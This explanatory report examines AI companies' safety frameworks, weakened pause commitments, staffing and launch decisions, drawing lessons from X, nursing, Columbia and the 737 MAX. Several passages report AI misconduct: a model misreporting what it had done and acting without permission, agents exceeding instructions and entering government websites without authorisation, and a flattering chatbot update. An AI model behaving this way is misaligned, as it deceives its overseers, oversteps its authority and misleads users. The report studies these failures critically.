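The median company scored 18% overall. A company that copied the best existing promise on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could close much of the gap without solving open scientific problems. The difference is largest in governance, where the median is 20% and the best promises add up to 75%, and where measures such as appointing a risk officer or an internal auditor don't require new research.

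The one-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means very little. If all the criteria had equal weight, moving a single score from 25% to 50% would change a company's total by about 0.4 points, so three such changes would reverse the order. The larger gap between those two and Google DeepMind is harder to explain away. (G42, an Emirati company, came third with 24%, but SaferAI had helped to write its framework.)

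xAI's governance score is the best warning against reading these numbers as a measure of practice. The company reportedly had two or three people on its safety team and still outscored Google DeepMind. It earned 75% for promising to protect staff who report problems. Its framework dates from August 2025, and Devin Kim, the former xAI engineer, says the company fired him the following month, just before he was due to present on safety. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge the problem themselves and give another xAI example, the release of Grok 4 without the system card that the company had committed to.

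The scores also don't measure whether a rule is good. A company could earn the points for precisely defining the dangerous level of a capability even if it set that level far too high.

The written rules still have some value for safety staff. An engineer who objects to a launch is in a much stronger position if the company has publicly promised not to launch under those conditions. If the framework mostly describes what the company "may" do, the engineer has no commitment to cite.

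### Promises to pause

Several early frameworks also committed companies to halting development, a larger step than holding back one product, if models developed dangerous abilities before the necessary protections were in place. The Future of Life Institute found that by July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped such commitments.

Anthropic's retreat drew the most criticism. Version 2.2 of its policy committed the company to pause training more capable models if it couldn't meet its own safety requirements. Version 3, from February 2026, removed the promise to pause unilaterally. One of the institute's reviewers described what remained as a commitment to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do, and wrote that the retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". METR's December 2025 count of eight companies with conditions for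 halting development includes Anthropic under its older policy.

Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the world may end up less safe. Stelling and colleagues credit the company with publishing its reasons at length, which xAI and Google DeepMind didn't do when they changed their frameworks. Publishing the reasons helps outsiders judge the change but doesn't replace the lost commitment.

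In April 2025, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* introduced a clause that allows it to adjust its own requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable protections. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI may do this only if the overall level of risk does not rise.

That condition is weaker than it looks. If one company releases a model that tells anyone how to attack power stations, a second company can truthfully say that loosening its own filter adds little risk, because attackers already have what they need. A third company can say the same. If both loosen their filters and the first company then repairs its model, attackers can still use the other two. The original mistake is now much harder to undo, even though each later decision was defensible by itself.

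Meta's framework has a similar effect, though it doesn't mention competitors' safeguards. Meta promises to stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and the company can't reduce the risk. Once a competitor sells a model with the same ability, Meta's model no longer uniquely enables the scenario.

The argument about competitors is much stronger for a long halt to training than for a delay of a few weeks to finish a filter. A company that stopped training for two years could lose its best researchers, most of its customers and its influence over other developers. Anthropic took about two weeks to get Fable 5 back on sale after the US government's order, and it remained a leading developer. A framework could therefore allow for competitors in its rules on training and still keep a firm rule on releases. OpenAI's framework partly does this. It forbids releasing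 a model with "High" capability until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks, but the clause about competitors lets the company change what counts as sufficient.

By June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that all three statements depended on many companies in several countries stopping together under rules that others could verify. None of the companies promised to stop first. The proposals also left open what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would judge.

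California law gives companies another reason to word their frameworks cautiously. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although it isn't yet clear what counts as a violation. A company that replaces "will" with "may" commits to less and so reduces its legal risk. xAI made that change in several places in August 2025, but the law hadn't taken effect yet and may not have been the reason. An earlier draft of xAI's framework had also set capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cybersecurity. The final version, published the month after Grok 4's release, omitted the thresholds.

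Some companies now set out their legal duties in a separate document from their voluntary commitments. Anthropic published its *Frontier Compliance Framework* in December 2025, and OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026. In it, OpenAI explains that its older Preparedness Framework will continue to cover practices that go beyond legal requirements. Separating the documents may encourage a company to promise more in the voluntary one, but it may also make those promises, which include the more demanding ones, harder to enforce.

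### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing model card

Google is a large company with many safety staff, but it still missed a simple commitment. It joined the White House commitments on safety reports in 2023, yet it released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card (its name for a system card). It published the card about three weeks later, on 16 April.

Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch at the time that the company considered the release experimental and would publish the card when the model became generally available. She said Google had already done safety testing and red teaming. The public could already use the model, and calling it experimental didn't change the risk to users. A trial release can be a sensible way to find faults before more people depend on a model, but if a company can postpone its report by calling a release experimental,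 the product team effectively decides when the promise applies.

A late model card doesn't prove that the safeguards were poor. Google may have finished all the tests but not the write-up, which would take a few people a few weeks. Outside testers were still working after the launch, so a card published on launch day couldn't have included their final results. But anyone who used the model at launch had no card to read first.

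Google could launch a model before its report was ready without breaking its own safety framework, because the framework, as Stelling and colleagues found, doesn't commit the company to publishing evaluation results. Google promised a report in the voluntary agreements instead. The framework gives no official the job of refusing a launch because the report isn't ready, so that promise is easy to miss however many people work on safety.

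### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, shortly after the attack on Hugging Face. The team had tested models for catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) describes the report and OpenAI's response a day later.

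The Financial Times did not withdraw its story after an OpenAI spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." OpenAI said its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

The two sides mostly agree on the facts but disagree about whether the new arrangement still counts as a team. According to the newspaper, senior staff in existing teams now each cover a subject such as biology or cybersecurity, which is close to what OpenAI describes. Nobody seems to have lost a job. The number of staff probably did not change on the day of the reorganisation, but they may have gained or lost a good deal of influence.

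A specialist who works alongside the engineers building cybersecurity safeguards learns about problems early and can help fix them. But a separate team can compare risks across subjects, and its leader has less reason to protect any one group's deadline. Constantin worries that no single team now sees all the risks together. That may overstate the loss, because Jain oversees all three subjects and the Safety Advisory Group still exists to review the results. The arrangement does depend more on Jain's standing with the company's leadership, though.

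On 6 August, about a week after the reported change in structure, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cybersecurity capability in its Astra model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how the company announced this the next day and restricted internal work on the model. Whatever happened to the team, its work still led to a decision that limited OpenAI's own work. But one decision a week after the change is little evidence of how well the new structure will work over time, since the same experts were presumably finishing evaluations they had already begun.

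The company reportedly made the change to streamline itself before selling shares to the public. If so, its incentives were mixed. Investors dislike the unexpected delays that a separate safety team with its own leader can cause, but they also dislike the lawsuits that result from weak safeguards.

### Three dismissals

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

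The researchers reject this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR was handled, and answered that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling what information leaves the company. Details of an unreleased model's weaknesses could help attackers, and a well-meaning researcher can still break a confidentiality rule. But METR can judge a model properly only if the people who know it best can speak freely. Employees who aren't sure what the rules allow will probably say less than they're permitted to. The dismissals could make employees more cautious in this way even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate.

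Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies promises not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, and at OpenAI these evaluators have no formal say over a launch. Their influence comes from what they learn and what they can publish, so staff who help them give them some of the influence that the framework doesn't.

OpenAI's written policy on raising concerns didn't settle how the company would treat such a case. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies in the AI Safety Index that have published a whistleblowing policy. In July 2026, before the dismissals, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute judged that OpenAI's record didn't match its policy. They made the same criticism of Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba.

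### Models that companies held back

Safety findings do sometimes stop a release. The best evidence comes from 2026, and most of it comes from OpenAI.

| Date in 2026 | What the company held back | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| April | General release of Anthropic's Mythos | Its ability to find and exploit software flaws |
| 7 August | Internal work on OpenAI's Astra that lacked new security controls | Possible "Critical" cybersecurity capability |
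| August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on OpenAI's next models for release; its largest planned training run, for longer | The Hugging Face incident and Astra's abilities |
| Late September | Training of OpenAI's most advanced models | Agents had exceeded their instructions |
| 28 September | OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception, and acting without permission |

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos before most of the year's accidents came to light. Its own assessment, which the Future of Life Institute cites, reported in April that Mythos had found thousands of unknown flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser. Mythos could write working attacks on them without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50 a run. Only selected users got access, and the public had to wait for Fable 5 in June. Anthropic kept this valuable product off the general market even though version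 3 of its policy, already in force, no longer committed it to pausing alone. It gave up less than it would have with a complete halt, because it could still earn money from Mythos and a reputation for restraint.

OpenAI's pause in August followed more directly from its framework's rule for "Critical" models. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until the required safeguards were in place. OpenAI acted because Astra might have reached the Critical level, and did not confirm that it had until 1 September. It treated uncertainty about the danger as a reason for more protection, as Anthropic had with Claude Opus 4.

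OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) confirms the two-week training pause and reports "great cost and delays to frontier research", which is believable given how much of the company's work stopped. OpenAI halted many research projects and reviewed each one before letting it continue. On 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. New monitors use about 20% as much computing power as the model activity they watch. OpenAI moved safety research into the new, more secure systems first, so its safety staff got back to work sooner than some of their colleagues.

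OpenAI paused training in late September after disclosing that agents had, among other things, entered government websites without authorisation. The company said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

A few days later OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Beaumont called this a delay, but Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that OpenAI had dropped the release and would work on the safety of later models instead. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* says only that OpenAI chose not to release it. Jain confirmed the decision and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

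Jain gave two reasons in an interview with Zeff. In tests, GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking the user, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. The model was better at finishing long jobs without help, but OpenAI seems to have found it hard to make a model both persistent and restrained.

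OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update because good user ratings outweighed testers' doubts. In September 2026 researchers again raised concerns during internal testing, but this time they had scores showing that the new model was worse than the old one. Neither model's fault falls within the three categories that OpenAI's framework tracks: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. After the GPT-4o update, the company had promised to treat bad behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, and it kept that promise in September 2026.

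Other circumstances made the decision easier. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, so customers still had a strong model. OpenAI was under heavy pressure after a summer of incidents, and it announced the decision a day before its president was due at a White House meeting on AI. A company might be less willing to hold back a model that its competitors had already surpassed. These circumstances don't disprove the safety reasons, but OpenAI might decide differently in a quieter year.

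It's also unclear who made any of these decisions. OpenAI published its August statements under the company's name. Jain spoke for the company in September, but neither her statement nor the interview as reported establishes whether she could have stopped the launch herself. Under the framework the leadership decides, so most likely her teams reported the problem and the leadership agreed. If so, GPT-6.1 Astra shows that safety staff at OpenAI can persuade the leadership when they have good measurements, but not that they would win if the leadership disagreed.

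The public record is also lopsided, because companies have good reason to announce that they held back a dangerous model and little reason to announce that they overruled someone who wanted to. Outsiders can't work out how often safety objections succeed without knowing how many were raised. A company could publish that number without revealing secrets, for example by stating in each system card whether the advisory group recommended a delay and how leadership responded.

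### Holding back a release while using the model inside

In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI described growing doubts about unreleased models. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed the companies could release their most powerful models safely. Some wanted to keep these models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Researchers and other employees also said they feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

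Mills doesn't name these sources, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. But more than two dozen is a large number for an anonymous report, and their fear about executives makes sense given the frameworks. OpenAI's leadership can reject the safety group's advice, and Anthropic's chief executive takes part in every major decision. Employees who doubt their leaders' judgement have few places to turn besides the board, a whistleblowing channel and the press.

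OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security and might hold back again even when that is costly. The spokesperson also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

The Hugging Face attack supports that objection and means that authority over launches covers only part of the risk. OpenAI's rule for "Critical" models also applies during development, but only after someone finds that a model may have reached that level. The staff who test for that level therefore need the authority to stop work on a model long before anyone sets a launch date.

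## What other industries show about safety staffing

AI companies rarely publish how many people work on safety, and outsiders seldom learn who tried to stop a launch. More is known about some other industries. A regulator made X disclose its staff cuts, researchers have compared nurse numbers with patient deaths, and investigators with access to internal documents have explained a space shuttle accident and two airliner crashes. These cases help separate the effects of a safety team's size, authority and deadlines, although each differs from AI in important ways.

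### X's staff cuts

Elon Musk bought Twitter, now X, in October 2022. In June 2023, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, used its legal powers to ask how many safety staff the company had before and after the takeover. eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024) gives X's answers. X's answers were incomplete at first, and eSafety formally found that the company had not complied. But eSafety did get staffing figures, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not provide any for the Future of Life Institute's voluntary survey.

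| Staff worldwide | 27 October 2022 | 31 May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers working on trust and safety | 279 | 55 | -80% |
| All trust and safety staff, including contractors | 4,062 | 2,849 | -30% |
| Content moderators employed by X (full-time equivalents) | 107 | 51 | -52% |
| Content moderators working as contractors | 2,613 | 2,305 | -12% |

After the takeover, the median time X took to respond to a report of hateful conduct rose from 10 to 12 hours for posts and from 16 to 28 hours for direct messages. The delay matters more for direct messages, because X had no automated tools looking for hate there and relied entirely on users' reports. (The figure for direct messages may also be less reliable. X identified only 18 hateful ones in the whole 16 months, so it may have had few reports to time.)

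Response times for posts rose by only 20%, far less than the cut in engineers, most likely because moderators handle the reports and X kept about 87% of its moderators. Engineers build and repair the moderators' tools, which can keep working for a while after the engineers leave. Response times from the first seven months alone could therefore make most of X's safety engineers look unnecessary. Three years later, X's filters weren't ready for the images that Grok produced. That may be a delayed effect of the cuts, though a lot else had changed at X by then.

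The workload also grew. Australian users sent about 865,000 reports of hateful conduct in the nine months before the takeover and 830,000 in the seven months after it, a 23% rise from roughly 3,100 a day to 3,800. If reports rose similarly elsewhere, the smaller staff had more to review, and the cuts can't account for all of the slowdown in responses.

Musk also changed how X treated hateful posts and the people who wrote them. X reinstated 6,103 banned accounts, apparently in Australia alone, including 194 suspended for hateful conduct, and gave the reinstated accounts no extra scrutiny. It also dissolved its outside safety council, and its policy now included making some posts less visible instead of removing them. eSafety cites an Institute for Strategic Dialogue study that found weekly antisemitic posts in English roughly doubled after the takeover, from 6,204 to 12,762. The staff cuts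 and the looser approach could both have contributed, and comparing one company before and after one event can't separate their effects.

A similar platform that kept its staff over the same months would have made a useful comparison, as would cuts that X made earlier in some countries than in others. Without either, the figures show only that X became slower after it lost staff, though the smaller workforce is a plausible cause. The growth in hate is harder to attribute to the size of the team, because the owner who cut staff also let banned users return.

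### Nurses and patient deaths

Hospitals provide much better evidence on staff numbers because there are many of them, their staffing varies, and they record deaths in much the same way. In 2014 Linda Aiken and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet* on nurse staffing and deaths among surgical patients in nine European countries. The study came out of RN4CAST, an EU-funded project that collected data from more than 33,000 nurses in 500 hospitals across 12 countries.

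In a keynote at the *European Academy of Nursing Science 2016 Summer Conference*, Sermeus (2016) reported the main result, that each extra patient per nurse raised the likelihood of a patient dying within 30 days of admission by 7%. One in four nurses also said they didn't have time to watch their patients properly. This suggests how a heavier workload could cause deaths, since a nurse who checks on a patient less often will take longer to notice that the patient is getting worse.

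About 1.2% of the patients in the study died. A 7% increase in the odds of death would raise that from 12 deaths per 1,000 patients to 12.8, or about one more death for every 1,200 patients. (For a risk this small, the odds of death and its probability are almost the same.) If the effect compounds, four extra patients per nurse would raise the risk by 31%, to nearly 16 deaths per 1,000.

The effect of one extra patient per nurse on deaths is too small to detect in a single ward. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 7% difference in the odds of death, researchers would need to compare two otherwise similar groups of about 280,000 patients each, with nurses in one group caring for one more patient than nurses in the other. If the workloads differed by four patients per nurse, they would need about 16,000 patients in each group. Staffing can therefore have an effect that people working in a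 hospital never notice, and the same could be true at an AI company with a few launches a year.

A large sample doesn't make the comparison fair, though. A hospital that can afford more nurses may also have better equipment, while one with very ill patients may need more nurses and still have more deaths. *The impact of nurse staffing levels and nurse's education on patient mortality*, a later study of hospital wards, reports a death rate of 2.05%, compared with 1.20% in the 2014 study, and attributes the gap mainly to the earlier study's restriction to surgical patients. That gap is about ten times as large as the effect of one extra patient per nurse. A study that didn't adjust for how ill patients were could easily miss the effect of staffing or find one that isn't there.

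A review described in *Consensus Development Project (CDP)* covered 35 studies and found strong evidence that wards or hospitals with fewer nurses had more deaths and falls. But almost all the studies were cross-sectional, meaning they compared different places at one point in time. If well-staffed hospitals also tend to be better in other ways, those differences could bias their results in the same way.

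One solution is to compare the same ward on different days. In *Nurse staffing and inpatient mortality in the English National Health Service*, Zaranko, Sanford and colleagues (2022) linked nurses' rosters to patient records in three English hospitals. They measured how far each ward fell short of its planned nursing hours each day, and adjusted for patients' characteristics, the day and lasting differences between wards. More patients died on days when a ward was short of nurses. Good equipment can't explain this, because a well-equipped ward is well equipped every day.

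Doctors and other staff also help keep patients alive. Rubbo, Saville and colleagues (2023) studied several groups of clinical staff at 138 hospital trusts in *Staffing levels and hospital mortality in England*, because counting only one group may exaggerate its effect. If a hospital hires nurses and doctors together, a study of nurses alone may attribute the doctors' effect to the nurses. Counts of AI safety teams have the same weakness when product engineers do part of the safety work.

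Nursing is the best evidence among these cases that the number of staff matters by itself. The kind of staff matters too, since every 10% increase in nurses with a bachelor's degree went with a 7% lower likelihood of death. But nurses can usually act on what they notice, or call someone who can, while safety staff at an AI company may have to persuade an executive to postpone a launch. The closest equivalents to nurses at an AI company are the people who review suspicious accounts and answer abuse reports. The nursing result is much weaker evidence about researchers who study future models.

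### Columbia's silent safety staff

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck the left wing about 82 seconds after launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives NASA's organisation as much weight as the foam.

The board found "chronic understaffing" in safety at NASA, where the manager responsible for the whole shuttle programme had a safety staff of one. But the board was more critical of how the safety staff depended on the people they were supposed to check. The shuttle programme paid NASA's centres for safety work and decided how much to buy. One official at the Johnson Space Center held four overlapping roles and had to give an independent assessment of work they had overseen themselves.

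After the foam strike, engineers asked for pictures of the wing. Managers refused because they had already decided that the foam posed no danger. The engineers then had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that could have shown it. The board concluded that NASA had wrongly put the burden of proof on the engineers. OpenAI later did much the same to the testers who had doubts about its GPT-4o update.

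The engineers estimated the damage with a computer model called Crater, although the foam was about 400 times larger than the objects the model was designed for. Safety staff took part in all three groups that dealt with the foam strike, but they were "largely silent" and didn't question the use of the model. Adding more safety officers might not have helped if they relied on the same programme for their budget.

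However, the problems of staff numbers and authority overlapped. The safety organisation couldn't do its own detailed analysis, so its staff had to either accept the engineers' conclusions or argue with people who almost always had more information. Giving such a team a veto wouldn't be enough without analysts who could tell when to use it.

NASA told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem, but the board found that this "did not reflect reality". Many people at AI companies may formally have a similar right, but it has little effect if using it damages their careers or if they have to overturn a conclusion that managers have already reached.

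Pressure to keep to the schedule for building the International Space Station made matters worse at NASA. Foam had come off the same part of the fuel tank on about 10% of the flights for which there was visual evidence, and each safe landing made the problem seem more acceptable. After a large piece came off in October 2002, managers classified the problem as less serious than earlier cases and kept flying.

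The board recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters, with no responsibility for costs or schedules. Only this authority could exempt the shuttle from technical standards, and it would check for itself that each launch was ready. The existing system was too permissive. NASA had granted exemptions for 3,233 of the 4,222 components whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and hadn't reviewed more than a third of those exemptions in ten years. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has much less power than the proposed authority because OpenAI's leadership can reject its advice.

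The Columbia Accident Investigation Board pointed to the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme as one model. The programme had operated reactors for a combined 5,500 years without a reactor accident. An independent body sets operating limits for the fleet's reactors, and the programme's leaders encourage staff to report bad news and minority opinions. But the programme differs from NASA in size, technology and missions, so its safety record doesn't prove that independence explains it. The board also warned that extra layers of protection can complicate an organisation and create new ways to fail.

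The engineers' lack of authority did the most damage at NASA, though staff shortages and schedule pressure contributed. The engineers noticed the danger in time to ask for pictures, but they couldn't make the managers look.

### Schedule pressure and the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led a flight-control system called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors of that type.

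The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) came from an 18-month investigation that used about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews. It blames faulty technical assumptions, poor management at Boeing and weak oversight by the US Federal Aviation Administration. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressures first among the five main factors.

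Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* quotes the House committee's finding that everyone at Boeing who worked on the MAX could see the pressure. Some employees also raised concerns about MCAS before the crashes, but according to AirInsight (2020), the committee found that Boeing addressed them inadequately or dismissed them. The aircraft's chief project engineer approved MCAS without fully understanding it. Boeing therefore had employees who saw a problem, but their concerns didn't change the design.

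The regulator was a weak check on Boeing, partly because it let Boeing employees do some of the certification work on its behalf. Like NASA's safety staff, these employees had to judge work that their employer's schedule depended on. Boeing and the regulator both suggested that the certification had followed the rules. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure replied, in effect, that the rules need fixing if a type of aircraft can meet all of them and still crash twice in five months. An AI company could also follow its own safety framework fully and still release a model with poor safeguards.

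Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan". That is a reason to be careful about how it divides the blame, but not to dismiss the records behind it.

Tight deadlines and engineers' lack of authority seem to have caused the damage together. A tight schedule is less dangerous when an engineer can stop the work, and a dismissed warning does less harm when there's still time to return to it. The committee's main findings don't include a shortage of safety engineers, so the case offers little support for simply hiring more.

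Pressure before certification can't explain everything that followed. The day before the first crash, another crew had the same failure on the same aircraft. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit told them which switches to use, and they landed safely. The captain reported several faults but didn't mention the switches, so the next crew didn't know about them. Boeing and the regulator then had more than four months to act before the second crash. As with AI models, some of the most important safety work came after the launch, and it depended on passing what one group had learned to the people who needed it.

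Accident inquiries like these can explain how schedule pressure contributed to a disaster, but they can't estimate how much it raised the risk. Most aircraft programmes have deadlines without ending in two crashes, and the inquiries don't look at the rushed projects that turned out fine. The nursing studies include the patients who survived, so they can estimate the size of an effect, but unlike the inquiries, they don't explain how people made particular decisions.

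### How far the comparisons apply to AI

An AI company may never learn that a customer used its model to commit fraud, whereas a hospital knows when one of its patients has died. X had a similar problem with hateful direct messages, because it used no automated tools to search for them. Its count of 18 mostly reflects how little it looked.

Serious failures at launch are easier to notice, but there are too few launches to study the way researchers study patients. Suppose 10% of launches with a well-staffed safety team go badly wrong, compared with 20% of those with a small team. Researchers would need about 200 launches of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The leading AI companies have released far fewer comparable models than that. Measuring how many hours experts need to break each model's safeguards would give more information per launch, but would still leave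 out harms that don't involve an attack.

AI products also change much faster. The shuttle programme had its foam problem for 22 years, and regulators certified the first 737 half a century before the MAX. An AI company might replace a model, retrain its filters and rewrite its usage rules in the same month. If it also hires 20 safety engineers that month, nobody can tell which change improved the product. Comparing a ward with itself on different days works because most things about the ward stay the same.

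Some mistakes do less harm because companies can fix them quickly. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, whereas NASA couldn't undo the breakup of the space shuttle Columbia. A short deadline is therefore less worrying when the risk is a chatbot with the wrong tone than when a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

People who want to misuse a model look for weak points and share what they find, and this is the hardest difference to allow for when comparing AI with other industries. Foam that hits a wing isn't aimed at its weakest part, and an illness doesn't change because a ward has hired another nurse. An extra nurse may help every patient on a ward a little, but an extra safeguards engineer may achieve almost nothing while an easy jailbreak remains open and a great deal by closing it, so it would be a mistake to expect a steady 7% improvement per person.

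Safeguards also weaken if nobody maintains them, because attackers adapt. A filter that blocks every known attack in January may fail in June if it isn't updated. A safety team can therefore stay the same size and still fall behind, and the effects of a staff cut may take months to appear. X is the closest comparison, since people who post abuse also change their wording to get past filters. But the effect of staffing is hardest to measure at X because of the owner's other decisions.

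The findings about authority need the least adjustment for AI companies, because they concern how people run an organisation. A safety team can depend on a product's managers for its budget, or have to prove danger before anyone will wait, at a company releasing a chatbot as much as at an agency launching a shuttle. The methods of the nursing studies are more useful for AI than the 7% figure. Companies could use their own records to compare weeks with more and fewer safeguards staff, adjusting for the number of attacks, and a regulator with powers like eSafety's could require them to provide the staffing figures.

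## Why a safety-focused company can still ship weak safeguards

NASA and Boeing both employed people who saw the danger before their accidents. An AI company that cares about safety and hires good people to work on it can also release a model with weak safeguards. Weak safeguards could be a sign of insincerity, but they could also have several more ordinary causes, each with a different remedy.

### Safety work that doesn't reach the product

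A company's safety staff may be working on something other than its products. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies' research increasingly concentrated on training and testing models before release. Only 4% of their papers dealt with high-stakes problems that arise when models are in use, such as persuasion, misinformation, or medical and financial advice. Strauss and colleagues also note that the protections in a company's own chatbot may be missing when another business builds a product on the same model. They found little published research on how well those businesses replace the missing protections.

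Like any count of papers, the 4% probably understates the companies' work on products. But the explanation fits OpenAI's GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. The company had researchers studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but its launch process didn't include a test for flattery. Research can reach a product quickly if someone's job is to build it in. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, for example, went from a research paper to a released model within months.

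Safety frameworks can narrow the effort further. The thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems with access to sensitive assets, and AI that automates research. Anthropic says it wants to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and handles other concerns elsewhere, such as in its usage rules. That's reasonable, but a danger on the list comes with required reports and an official responsible for them, while work on other dangers shares whatever staff time is left. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised companies for an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" and for not discussing how they chose the risks.

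A safety-focused company can still ship weak safeguards if it concentrates on a short list of dangers. Claude is the best example, because its biology filters withstood thousands of hours of attacks while criminals used it for extortion. But if Anthropic had divided the same engineers among 20 dangers, it might not have built a good defence against any of them.

### Tests squeezed in at the end

When managers choose the launch date first, safety staff can only look for faults in the time that remains. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object to relying on such late testing. They write about safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. In aerospace, they explain, an engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and testing is only one of many steps. A company that starts its safety case just before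 release risks what they call "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision already made.

A safety-focused company can still ship weak safeguards when it leaves little time for testing. The obvious example is OpenAI, which tested GPT-4o for a week before launch, although nobody has shown that a longer test would have found a catastrophic flaw.

A safety policy can also create time pressure. Anthropic's first framework required a full assessment of its models every three months. The company extended the interval to six months in October 2024 because the original schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over more thorough testing and better methods.

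### A launch decision with numbers

Even a company with good testers and a flexible launch date may decide that waiting isn't worth the money. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that companies invest too little in preventing harm to people who aren't their customers, because companies bear less of that harm than society does.

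Suppose a model is ready and the testers ask for one more week. The delay would cost the company R in lost business. With probability p, the testers would find a serious flaw, which the engineers would fix before launch. If the company launched with the flaw, it would lose h in fines, compensation and customers, and society, including the company, would lose H. The table uses invented values of $20 million for R, 5% for p, $100 million for h and $2 billion for H.

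| | Counting only the company's losses | Counting everyone's losses |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from launching with the flaw | h = $100 million | H = $2 billion |
| Expected loss that the delay prevents | p × h = $5 million | p × H = $100 million |
| Cost of the delay | R = $20 million | R = $20 million |
| Better choice | Launch | Wait |
| Value of p above which waiting pays | 20% | 1% |

The company launches, although waiting would prevent five times as much expected harm as it costs. It would make the same choice for any p between 1% and 20%. (The delay may cost society more or less than R. Customers lose a week of using a better model, but some of the company's lost sales go to its competitors.)

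Better testers don't necessarily change this decision. Suppose the 5% in the example comes from a 10% chance that the model has a serious flaw and a 50% chance that the testers would find it. A team that found it 90% of the time would raise p to 9%, but p × h would be only $9 million, still less than the cost of the delay. A faster team would make more difference. If it could do the same work in one day, the delay would cost about $3 million, less than the $5 million the company expects to save, so even a selfish company would wait.

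Regulators and courts can change the decision by raising h. In this example, the company would wait if it expected the flaw to cost it more than $400 million. California's fine of up to $1 million for violating a safety framework is far too small to do that alone, but lawsuits and lost customers can cost much more. Askell and colleagues point out that a company may give too little weight to the worst disasters because it can't lose more than it is able to pay. If a company worth $500 billion caused $10 trillion in damage, it could pay for at most 5%.

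A filter that stays in place for years creates the same problem. The company pays for the computing power and loses customers when the filter wrongly refuses requests, while many of the people the filter protects have never been customers. When xAI's Grok "undressed" people in photos, those people bore most of the harm, and the app's downloads rose during the scandal.

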